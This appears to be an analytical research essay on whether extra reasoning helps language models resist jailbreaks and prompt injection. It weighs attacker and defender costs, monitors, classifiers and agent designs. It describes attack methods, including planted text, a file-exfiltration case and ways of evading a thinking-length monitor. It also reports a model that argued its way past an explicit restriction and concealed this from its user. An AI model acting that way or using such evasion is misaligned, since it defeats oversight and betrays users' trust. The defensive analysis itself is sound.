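Suppose w is 5%. At low effort, a is 10% and b is 30%, so the overall rate is 11%. At high effort, a falls to 4% but b rises to 40%, because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to go wrong, and the overall rate is 5.8%. A developer looking only at the overall rate would conclude that high effort had nearly halved the risk, and would miss the rise in b.

But an adaptive attacker can change w. An attacker who learns to get the model stuck every time succeeds 40% of the time at high effort and 30% at low effort. The developer's average was correct for the test's mixture of attacks, but the attacker no longer uses that mixture.

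OpenAI's comparison does not prove that the extra thinking caused the failures, because the researchers did not choose at random which cases got the most thinking. A confusing attack might both make the model think for longer and be more likely to succeed, just as patients who spend longest in hospital tend to be the sickest. In the example, suppose high effort had lowered b from 30% to 20%. Thinking would then have helped against both kinds of attack, yet attacks that got the model stuck would still succeed five times as often as ordinary ones.

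A better test would make the model answer at several points in the same chain of thinking. If the attack succeeded more often at later points, the extra thinking would have done harm. The test could distinguish chains in which longer thinking did harm from chains that were long only because the case was hard. Ri and colleagues used a similar method to study refusals.

Newer models still sometimes think unproductively. External users who tried Anthropic's Opus 5 before its release said it could overthink and do worse at higher effort levels. Internal users described loops in which it kept reconsidering its answer or rechecking work it had already verified. These reports concern ordinary tasks, not attacks, but an attacker could try to trigger the same behaviour.

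Thinking can also lead a model to break a rule it has understood. In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, a near-final version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to use command-line tools to fetch web pages. In its thinking, the model acknowledged that the instruction was unambiguous, but then argued that a literal reading would be absurd and decided the restriction did not apply. It fetched the page and did not tell the user. This was a rare event, and nobody had attacked the model.

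### Whether monitoring thinking length can catch these attacks

Companies can see how long their models think, even when customers cannot read the thinking. Zaremba and colleagues point out that this helps the defender against "think less" attacks, because a monitor can flag cases where the model did unusually little thinking. The company could then rerun the request with more thinking before the model takes any action.

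How much thinking is normal depends on the task. Two seconds is normal for a greeting but suspicious before a bank transfer. A single threshold for every request would flag many harmless greetings or miss a transfer approved too quickly. Monitoring thinking time should work best in a narrow product, such as an agent that processes invoices, where the company knows how much thinking a typical case takes.

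Zaremba and colleagues propose this monitor only for short thinking. A monitor could also flag long thinking, but difficult problems legitimately need more time. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks, and half of the attacks cause unusually long thinking. A monitor that flags the longest 5% of cases raises 500 alarms and catches five attacks. Having people review every alarm may be impractical. The company could instead stop and restart the model, but this would interrupt many hard tasks that needed the time.

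Comparing each request with similar ones would reduce false alarms, but a single long chain of thought is still weak evidence of an attack. Thinking length was also a poor guide to individual cases in Davidson's study of hate speech decisions. Many long chains from the same account or web page would be stronger evidence of an attack.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can also aim for a normal amount of thinking. This may not be difficult, since most of OpenAI's other attacks did not noticeably change how long the models thought. Monitoring thinking time can make it harder to manipulate, but it does not protect against an attack that works within the usual time.

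## What attack and defence each cost

Longer thinking can be useful even when it doesn't stop an adaptive attacker, because it may make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. But the defender also pays for the extra thinking, usually on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. The defence should therefore be judged by how much it raises the attacker's costs for each extra dollar the defender spends.

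### A simple cost model

Suppose a company handles n requests a day and its model thinks for T tokens on each one, at a price of c per token. The daily bill for thinking is

D = ncT

An attacker pays a fixed cost F to find a method, then a cost a for each attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so one success costs

A = F + a/p

*TRACE* (2026), which tests jailbreaks spread over several messages, uses a similar measure. It divides the attacker's average spending by the success rate, then scores a defence by the ratio of that figure with the defence to the figure without it.

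Now suppose the success probability falls as a power of thinking length, so that p = k/T^β. Here k is a constant and β (beta) measures how much protection extra thinking buys. The cost of one success becomes

A = F + aT^β/k

Doubling inference-time compute doubles D, multiplies the attacker's expected attempts by 2^β, and leaves F unchanged. The last column of the table assumes that F was half of the attacker's original total cost.

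| β | Defender's bill | Attacker's expected attempts | Attacker's total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 2 | × 1.19 | × 1.09 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 1.41 | × 1.21 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| 2 | × 2 | × 4 | × 2.5 |

When β is below 1, the defender's costs grow by a larger percentage than the attacker's. The defender may still benefit, because the aim is to prevent harm and a small increase in the attacker's costs can deter casual attackers.

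A single value of β is a simplification, because β varies between kinds of attack. In OpenAI's experiments, more thinking nearly stopped some attacks, made no difference to others and occasionally helped the attacker, in which case β is negative.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a company adds 2,000 tokens of thinking to each of its 10 million daily requests, at $10 per million tokens. The 20 billion extra tokens would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. An attacker's expected attempts would rise from 11 to about 23, roughly the increase that Zaremba and colleagues measured between the lowest and highest levels of thinking in their trial with human attackers.

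Suppose each attempt takes five minutes of a person's time, worth $2.50. The attacker's expected cost then rises by $30, from $27.50 to $57.50. It would take about 6,700 such attackers a day for their combined extra cost to match the company's.

It is more useful to compare the cost of defence with the harm it prevents. If 500 people a day attack the model and 100 of them give up because of the extra effort, the company pays $2,000 for each attack it prevents. That is a good price if the attack would have led to a large theft, but far too high if it would only have produced a rude poem.

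Pairing 2,000 tokens with a doubling of attempts is an assumption, because the levels in OpenAI's trial were settings, not token counts. β would be about 0.5 if the highest level used 4 times as much thinking as the lowest, and about 0.26 if it used 16 times as much. The benefit could also be much smaller on newer models. *Climbing the Hill* found a difference between low and high effort on GPT-5.6-Terra that raises the expected number of attempts only from 5.2 to 5.7.

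The price of tokens matters just as much. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens. At that price, the extra thinking in the example would cost $5.4 million a day.

### Why attackers may pay very little

An attacker who finds a reusable method can spread the cost of finding it over every later use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated this cost for leading models in July 2026. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning methods that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one or more of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

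The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When experts guided the choice of 500 further combinations, 385 worked against Grok, 231 against Gemini, and none against the other two models.

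At these prices, a method that works 1,000 times adds 6 to 28 cents to the cost of each use. The estimates assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software, so a beginner would pay more. They also leave out attacks that adapt to the target, which might expose weaknesses in the two models that resisted every attack tested.

Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold between models. They credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which can include separate filters as well as the model's own judgement. They did not vary how much the models think, but this spread suggests that a company with weak safeguards should probably improve those before paying for more thinking. An attacker can also switch to whichever capable model is cheapest to break, so one company's extra thinking may only send the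 attacker to another company's model.

Attackers can save money by preparing attacks on a small model of their own, where nobody can ban them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then used them on one with 8 billion, where they succeeded 15% of the time. The success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off, so spending more on the small model would have gained little.

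Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, this amount rose 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's internal calculations, but only 2.8-fold for one that fills in ready-made templates. Even the 20-fold figure overstates the gain in resistance, because it includes the computation used to run the target model, and the largest model was about 15 times the size of the smallest.

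The attacking model doesn't need as much compute as its target. OpenAI's automated attacker used a small reasoning model to write its attempts.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* gives a theoretical reason why a larger defence budget may not keep up. Suppose attackers want one kind of harmful answer and can disguise the request in m ways. If one unit of budget fully protects against one disguise, a defender with b units can hold the attacker's success rate to

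1 − b/m

If the attacker has 20 techniques and the defender has a budget of 10, the attacker succeeds half the time. Combining the techniques in pairs gives 190 disguises and raises the success rate to about 95%. Combining them in threes gives 1,140 disguises and raises it to about 99%. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* lists inference-time compute among the things the defender's budget could represent.

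This result assumes that protection against one disguise does not help with any other. The case for reasoning from a policy rests on the opposite assumption, that a model can recognise a request in many disguises by working out what it means. The formula is best read as a worst case for a defender whose model cannot do this.

### Attacks that inflate the defender's bill

Some attacks are meant only to make a model think for longer. Kumar and colleagues planted unrelated reasoning problems in material that models read while answering questions. The models worked through these problems but generally still answered correctly, so users had little reason to notice. Thinking increased 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of questions, and up to 17-fold in coding agents.

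These multiples often start from a small base. In one test, o1 used about 920 thinking tokens normally and about 13,500 under attack. At $10 per million tokens, that raises the cost of an answer from about 1 cent to 14 cents.

The attacker can also send such a prompt directly. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports that its prompts caused, on average, 6.5 to 7 times as much thinking as ordinary questions across open and commercial models. But when Kumar and colleagues tested that method on o1 as a baseline for their own, it increased thinking by only 12%. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes other attacks, including hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training and inputs that interfere with the model's ability to stop.

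To include these attacks in the cost model, let w be the share of requests they affect and g the factor by which they lengthen thinking. The defender's bill becomes

D = ncT(1 + w(g − 1))

If 1% of requests contain planted text that multiplies thinking by 13, the bill rises by 12%. In the worked example, that adds $24,000 a day, or $90,000 if the factor is 46. To plant the text, the attacker may only have had to edit a popular web page.

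A strict limit on thinking would cap how much extra computation this attack can cause, but it would hurt performance on difficult requests. Kumar and colleagues tested several defences and found that most either failed or made the model worse at its ordinary tasks. Filters caught generic planted problems more easily than ones related to the page's subject, and removing the related ones could remove useful information too. A company that lets its model think for longer to resist manipulation therefore makes it somewhat more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

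### Who pays for the thinking

When a service charges by the token, attackers pay for the thinking that their own attempts cause. The cost per attempt is then a + cT, and the expected cost of a success is

A = F + (a + cT)T^β/k

If token charges make up most of the cost per attempt, doubling the thinking tokens multiplies the attacker's spending on attempts by nearly 2^(1+β). For any positive β, the attacker's spending can therefore grow by a larger factor than the defender's bill, which doubles. The amounts may still be tiny, as in the worked example, where the extra 2,000 tokens add 2 cents to each attempt, or 46 cents over 23 attempts. On a free or flat-fee service, the attacker pays nothing extra.

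In a prompt injection, the user or the company running the agent nearly always pays for the compute the model uses to read and reason about the planted text. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) measures these costs for a system that automatically writes repairs in response to bug reports. A malicious report cost about $0.0003 to generate, while each repair run cost about $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much. In 90% of cases, the software's owner paid for the kind of change the attacker wanted, which made the software less secure.

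Checking reports before starting a repair was much cheaper. The best checker cost about $0.0027 per report and caught 47% of the malicious ones. Ignoring false alarms, it would pay for itself in avoided repair runs if more than about 1 report in 150 were malicious. A cheap check before an expensive run is therefore sensible even if it misses half of the attacks, but the attacks it misses still need a different defence.

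A prompt injection only works if someone's agent reads the planted text, and the attacker may never find out why an attempt failed.

### What works in the defender's favour

Companies already pay for a lot of thinking because it improves ordinary answers. Zaremba and colleagues emphasise this advantage over many other defences, which often make a model more robust but less useful. Only the thinking that a company would not otherwise buy counts as a security cost. If better answers justify 1,800 of the 2,000 extra tokens in the worked example, security accounts for the other 200, which cost $20,000 a day.

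A company can also save money by having the model think longer only about risky requests, as Zaremba and colleagues suggest for high-stakes uses. Applying the extra 2,000 tokens to 1% of traffic would cost $2,000 a day. But attackers will then try to make their requests look like the other 99%. The safest trigger for the extra thinking is one that an attacker cannot disguise, such as the agent being about to send money. The attacker needs the agent to take that action, so making the message look harmless does not avoid the trigger.

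Bans and rate limits raise the cost of each attempt, which makes longer thinking by the model more valuable as a defence. Suppose a company bans an account after five suspicious attempts, and longer thinking raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from 11 to 23. The attacker then needs five accounts instead of three. If a new account costs 10 cents, the two extra accounts add 20 cents to the attacker's bill. If each account requires a verified identity that costs $500 to fake, they add $1,000. Bans do little to stop prompt injection, where the attacker may have no account, or attacks on open models that attackers run themselves.

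Fast repairs limit how often an attacker can reuse a jailbreak. If one that cost $278 to find works 1,000 times before the company blocks it, the search costs about 28 cents per use, compared with about $28 if it works only 10 times.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models this effect mathematically. When attack costs were low, a defender who could also invest in faster repair had a total cost of 4.10, compared with 6.57 for one who could invest only in finding weaknesses. The expected duration of a compromise fell from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's time units. Faster repair also gave the attacker less reason to invest. Once attack costs were high enough, the existing defences deterred attacks and the defender gained nothing by spending more. These numbers depend on the model's parameters, but they suggest comparing the cost of extra thinking with the cost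 of finding and blocking successful methods sooner.

### What the scaling studies measured

The best measurements of how the compute needed for attack and defence grows concern training compute. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared the compute used for attacks with that used for adversarial training. They worked mainly with classifiers, which sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate email.

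In the spam task, the researchers measured how much compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. The slope of attacker compute against defender training compute, both on logarithmic scales, is the training equivalent of β. It was below 1 at every model size, so when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to maintain its success rate. With a slope of 0.5, for example, it would need 41% more.

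The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, a large enough model will take more compute to attack than to defend, but none of the models tested was that large. The trend was less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the same data in October using a preregistered method. Canale kept the strength of the final attack fixed and asked how much adversarial training compute each model needed to hold the attack's success rate to 10% or less. Across eight models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for defence.

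The compute used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, grew in direct proportion to model size. As a share of pretraining compute, defence compute therefore fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is compatible with the results of Howe and colleagues. Larger models can hold off an attacker of fixed strength with a smaller share of their compute, but an attacker who keeps adding compute can still keep up at any given model size.

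The exponent of 0.60 may be too low. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more gradually, which may have inflated the compute they needed. The four smallest models shared a training recipe, but the estimate from them alone, 0.25, is too uncertain to show whether 0.60 is too low. The choice of training attack also mattered, because no model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack.

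Neither study gives a value of β for thinking. A company pays for adversarial training once, however many requests its model later receives, but its spending on thinking doubles when traffic doubles. If McDonald and colleagues are right that thinking helps more after training on attacked data, such training raises β. A company with a low β might then get more protection by moving some of its thinking budget into training.

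*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) studies the attacker's inference compute. The attack makes many small changes to a refused request and samples answers until one is harmful. Earlier researchers had reported that the share of requests that withstand N variations falls as a fixed power of N. Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the power keeps rising with N, from about 0.1 at two variations to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 variations.

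Doubling the number of variations leaves 93% of the surviving requests unbroken at a power of 0.1, but only 25% at a power of 2. A developer who tested 100 variations and assumed a fixed power would therefore overestimate how well the model withstands 10,000.

An attacker can use the same budget to try new variations or to get repeated answers to an old one. Biroli found that both added equally to the chance of success at first, but repeated answers eventually brought diminishing returns. The better choice therefore depends on how much of the budget each variation or answer uses.

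The shape of these curves is more reliable than the absolute number of attempts. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, they judged only 14% of those flagged by the main automated grader to be harmful. Most of the tests also altered the model's internal representation of the request, which customers of a commercial service cannot do. None of the five models was a reasoning model, so the study cannot show how longer thinking would change the effort an attack takes.

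Zaremba and colleagues come closest to measuring how much more effort an attacker needs as the model thinks for longer. Their grids show this along lines where the attack success rate stays constant. But the researchers measure effort in different units for different attacks, and they did not convert either side's effort into money.

To estimate β for a current model, researchers could let an attacker adapt separately to each of several thinking budgets and record the resources both sides use at the same attack success rate. They would need to count the resources used to find an attack method separately from those used to run it, since an attacker may need to find the method only once.

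## The risk that remains after longer thinking

Some attacks still work even when they require more resources. How much these attacks matter depends on how many tries an attacker gets and what a success is worth.

### How a small failure rate grows

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100. If attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%.

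The independence formula overestimates the risk here because it treats every scenario as equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that a share v of the scenarios is vulnerable, that each attempt on those succeeds with probability q, and that the others never give way. The chance of success within k attempts is then

v(1 − (1 − q)^k)

If 63% of scenarios are vulnerable and an agent in one of them has a 7.5% chance of failing on each attempt, the model gives an overall failure rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100. These figures are very close to the measured results, but two adjustable numbers can easily fit three results, so the model is only an illustration. In reality, vulnerability probably varies by degree. Still, the model explains why the average is a poor guide for any one company. An agent in a vulnerable scenario has a 54% chance of failing within 10 attempts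 and will almost certainly fail within 100, while an agent in a resistant scenario is safe however often the attacker tries.

Risk can also grow faster than the single-attempt rate suggests. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several messages. An attacker would need 35 independent attempts at the baseline rate to have a 78.5% chance of at least one success.

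In prompt injection, an attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of sending one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of obeying, the attack will succeed once on average. But many of the agents run the same model, so the results may be strongly correlated. The email might fail everywhere or work on every inbox set up in a certain way.

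### Where frontier models stand

The table gives recent results for Claude models, all with thinking on. "Safeguards" here means defences aimed specifically at prompt injection. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of that model's system card, and the others from the system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Model and test | Kind of attack | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts | The same with safeguards |
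|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Opus 5, enlarged benchmark | Fixed | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 | Not reported |
| Fable 5.1, enlarged benchmark | Fixed | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | Adaptive | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 | 2 of 14 |
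| Fable 5.1, coding | Adaptive | 56.9% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, browser use | Developed against Opus 4.7 | 2.6% | 10 of 110 scenarios within 10 | 0 of 110 |

Fable 5.1's results range from very good to very poor. Gray Swan takes its benchmark's attacks from public contests. Models in those contests usually do worse on the benchmark because the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not in the contests. The 1.0% is therefore the success rate of attacks that nobody had tailored to Fable 5.1. Even within that benchmark, the rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

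The result for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in the July system card to 4.8% in the September one, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The later test also let safety classifiers pass some requests to another model, but that made little difference to Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, so the harder attacks probably explain most of the increase.

The coding test used a stronger version of Gray Swan's Shade attacker, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The attacker practised on the 40 test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive. The result of 38 of 40 is best read as a stress test and doesn't estimate how likely a company's own coding agent is to fail.

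A safeguard against misuse also contributed to the failures in coding. Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that check for hacking and pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. They passed on about 64% of the requests in this test. Every successful attack worked on Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. These fallbacks probably made prompt injection easier. With an earlier version of the attacker, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios in July and 27 in September, when the test first included the fallbacks.

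The 2,826 failed attacks do not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune. If each attack had a 0.1% chance of working, all 2,826 would still fail about 6% of the time. The requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 also looked the least like hacking, so they may have been easier to handle safely.

Another problem is that two tests can rank the same OpenAI models in opposite orders. Anthropic reports that attacks from the first version of Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI used its own attacking model, trained by self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that this model's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol did best against the benchmark's fixed attacks and worst against the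 trained attacker's indirect ones, although the differences in the second test are small. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% not refused, down from 41%. This is a large improvement on jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists prompt injection.

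Newer models are not always more robust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. The same researchers found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Later Claude models regained some robustness. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. But in tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

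Longer thinking does not explain all of these gains. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new training techniques. When both models had thinking on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.9% of attempts against Opus 5 but only 19.5% against Sonnet 5, so something other than the presence of thinking must explain most of that gap.

Anthropic disclosed in September that runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used thinking, which undermines the July system card's coding and computer-use comparisons for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios with thinking and in four without it.

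### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Disguising a harmful request in a complicated way takes up some of the model's attention, and earlier studies found that models gave worse answers under such attacks. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It once gave developers some reason to hope that a jailbroken model would be a poor assistant.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, retained their capabilities when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five sets of multiple-choice questions that mainly tested biological knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

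After a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. In percentage points, the average losses were 20.4 and 7.1. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still beat an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets.

The more capable models lost less performance partly because they could decode disguised requests that confused the weaker ones. Extended thinking also increased the share of jailbreaks that barely reduced the model's performance. Working out what a disguised request means can therefore help the defender if the model then refuses, as in OpenAI's cipher example, or the attacker if it answers.

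Let s be the chance that an attack gets through and u the harm that the resulting answer makes possible. The expected harm per attack is s × u. Suppose longer thinking halves s from 10% to 5% but also doubles u, because the answers are more useful to the attacker. The expected harm then stays the same. Longer thinking reduces expected harm only if s falls by a larger factor than u rises, but almost all robustness tests measure only s.

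The jailbreak tax remains on some tasks. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning and 12.0% on questions that mostly require recall. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training lost 40%. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough proxy for the practical help a weapon-maker would need. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a frontier model is safe. This is sensible because the tax shrank quickly as the models improved.

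### Classifiers

If an attack can leave the model fully capable, defences that do not rely on the model's judgement become more important. The most common is a classifier, a separate program or smaller model that inspects the main model's inputs or outputs. It can block an answer that the main model wrongly decided to give, but it can't recognise a harmful purpose that leaves no trace in the text. Attackers can also adapt to it.

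Zhu and colleagues tested one automated attack against a classifier that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. On three Claude models, 92% to 100% of the exchanges from 25 harmful prompts got past the classifier, and the attack reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. Most of the other known jailbreaks rarely got past it.

Anthropic's classifiers for prompt injection, which it calls probes, inspect the results of web searches and other tool calls before the model acts on them. In the stronger coding test, they cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. At those average rates, the attacker needs about eight attempts instead of two. This gives almost no protection against someone with 200 attempts, but it helps much more if the company notices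 the failures and shuts the attacker out after the third.

In some products, Anthropic pairs the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, a combination called auto mode. Auto mode reduced successful browser attacks from 81 of 129 scenarios to one on Opus 4.8, and from 71 to none on Mythos 5. An attack has to get past both layers to succeed. If the probes miss 20% of attacks and the action classifier misses 10%, together they miss 2% when their mistakes are independent. If the same attacks fool both, they can miss as many as 10%, and an adaptive attacker will look for those attacks.

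### Limits on what an agent can do

Restricting an agent's permissions reduces the harm from an attack that gets past other defenses. For example, planted text can't make an agent send money if the agent has no ability to send it, however persuasive the text is. But these restrictions don't protect against attacks that do harm through actions the agent is allowed to take.

VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork, a product that lets Claude work with a user's files. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a document, and Claude sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own online service. The sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) allowed connections to that service, so it did not stop the theft. The attack worked on Opus 4.5 as well as the much weaker Haiku. Willison objected to relying on users to watch for signs of an attack, since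 non-programmers cannot be expected to recognise them.

Which setting looks safest depends heavily on the attacker and on which model ends up answering. For Opus 4.6, attacks failed every time in coding but often worked in computer use. For Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario but in only two of the 14 computer-use ones. VentureBeat concludes from the Opus 4.6 results that narrow, constrained settings are the safest. Narrow permissions are good advice, but the Opus 4.6 comparison is weak support for them because the pattern didn't hold for Fable 5.1.

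### Designs that separate data from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to build the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposes one such system, CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each action against written rules.

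Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The plan is to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages, the agent won't forward them, because the plan has no such step and the model reading the email can't add one.

The attacker can still change the values the agent uses. A false invoice might contain the attacker's account number, and the agent would pay it unless a rule limits payments to accounts the company already knows. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, planted text can make the summary false without triggering any action. The design also doesn't suit tasks the agent can't plan in advance. People also have to write the rules, so gaps in the policy can carry over into the software.

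Within those limits, and unlike longer thinking, this kind of design gives protection that does not weaken as the attacker makes more attempts, because it comes from how the parts connect. The design does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harmful request is itself the plan.

### Enforcement against accounts

Banning or restricting accounts directly limits the number of attempts. If a jailbreaker faced the same odds as in the simple model of the Opus 4.5 results, a limit of five attempts per account would reduce the chance of success from 63% to about 20%. Four accounts would allow 20 attempts and raise the chance to 50%.

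A company can also see patterns that the model cannot. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, attackers learned from earlier sessions, which the defending model did not remember. OpenAI says its safeguards now handle context across conversations better, and that it looks for abuse both while the model is answering and afterward. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

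Detection after the fact can end a fraud campaign that needs weeks of help, but it comes too late when the attacker wanted only one answer. Like bans, it also does little against prompt injection or people who run open models themselves.

Verification gives vetted users more access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those areas can apply for Mythos. Vetting can fail if an approved organisation employs someone dishonest or loses control of its account.

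### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Opinions differ on whether developers will eventually fix prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* provides the best evidence for optimism, reporting that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The same article also reports that OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

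Optimists can also point to a steep improvement in the model itself. In Anthropic's browser tests with thinking on and no safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% against Opus 4.8 to 3.7% against its successor, Opus 5. Developers also don't need a perfect model if they can combine several imperfect defenses, or use a design that prevents planted text from determining which actions the system takes.

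Pessimists reply that a score of zero applies only to the attacks in the test. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. They are not, and an attacker will look for cases the test left out. In the later browser test of 110 scenarios, Anthropic tested newer models with attacks that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7, so nobody had designed the attacks to defeat auto mode. Fable 5's only failure with auto mode on came after a classifier had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

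Longer thinking may also leave some risk because people want agents to act on what they read. An assistant that handles email should move a meeting when a colleague asks, but it should not send the company's accounts to a stranger who asks for them. Both requests come from someone other than the user, so the assistant has to judge them by who sent them and what the user would want. A rule against obeying any text in an email would stop the injection, but it would also block legitimate requests such as moving the meeting.

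The two sides are partly talking about different goals. Eliminating particular outcomes looks achievable. A company can build an agent so that no email can make it pay an unknown account, and can check that the software enforces this. Preventing planted text from ever influencing an agent in a way its user would not want is much harder, because the agent has to be influenced by text to be useful. For that broader goal, OpenAI's concession is better supported than a claim of success based on tests in which no attack worked.

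### How much risk is tolerable

A failure rate that is acceptable for one use can be reckless for another. Let n be the number of attacks in a year, s the chance that each succeeds, H the harm from a success and B the yearly loss that the company or society is willing to accept. The risk is tolerable if

s ≤ B/(nH)

Suppose a company faces 100,000 attacks a year and accepts up to $10,000 in losses from them. If each successful attack produces a rude poem that costs the company $1 in embarrassment, it can tolerate a success rate of 10%. If each one diverts a $5,000 payment, the rate can be no higher than 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate on fixed attacks would be easily low enough for the poems but 50 times too high for the payments. The company would do better to require approval for payments than to hope that more thinking lowers the rate enough.

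Even a very small success rate can be too high when the result could be a catastrophe. Suppose 100 capable people a year try to get help with a weapon that would do $100 billion of damage, and society accepts an expected loss of $10 million a year. If every success led to an attack, the success rate s could be no higher than one in a million. To support a rate that low by testing alone, a developer would need about 3 million test attempts without a success, and those attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers.

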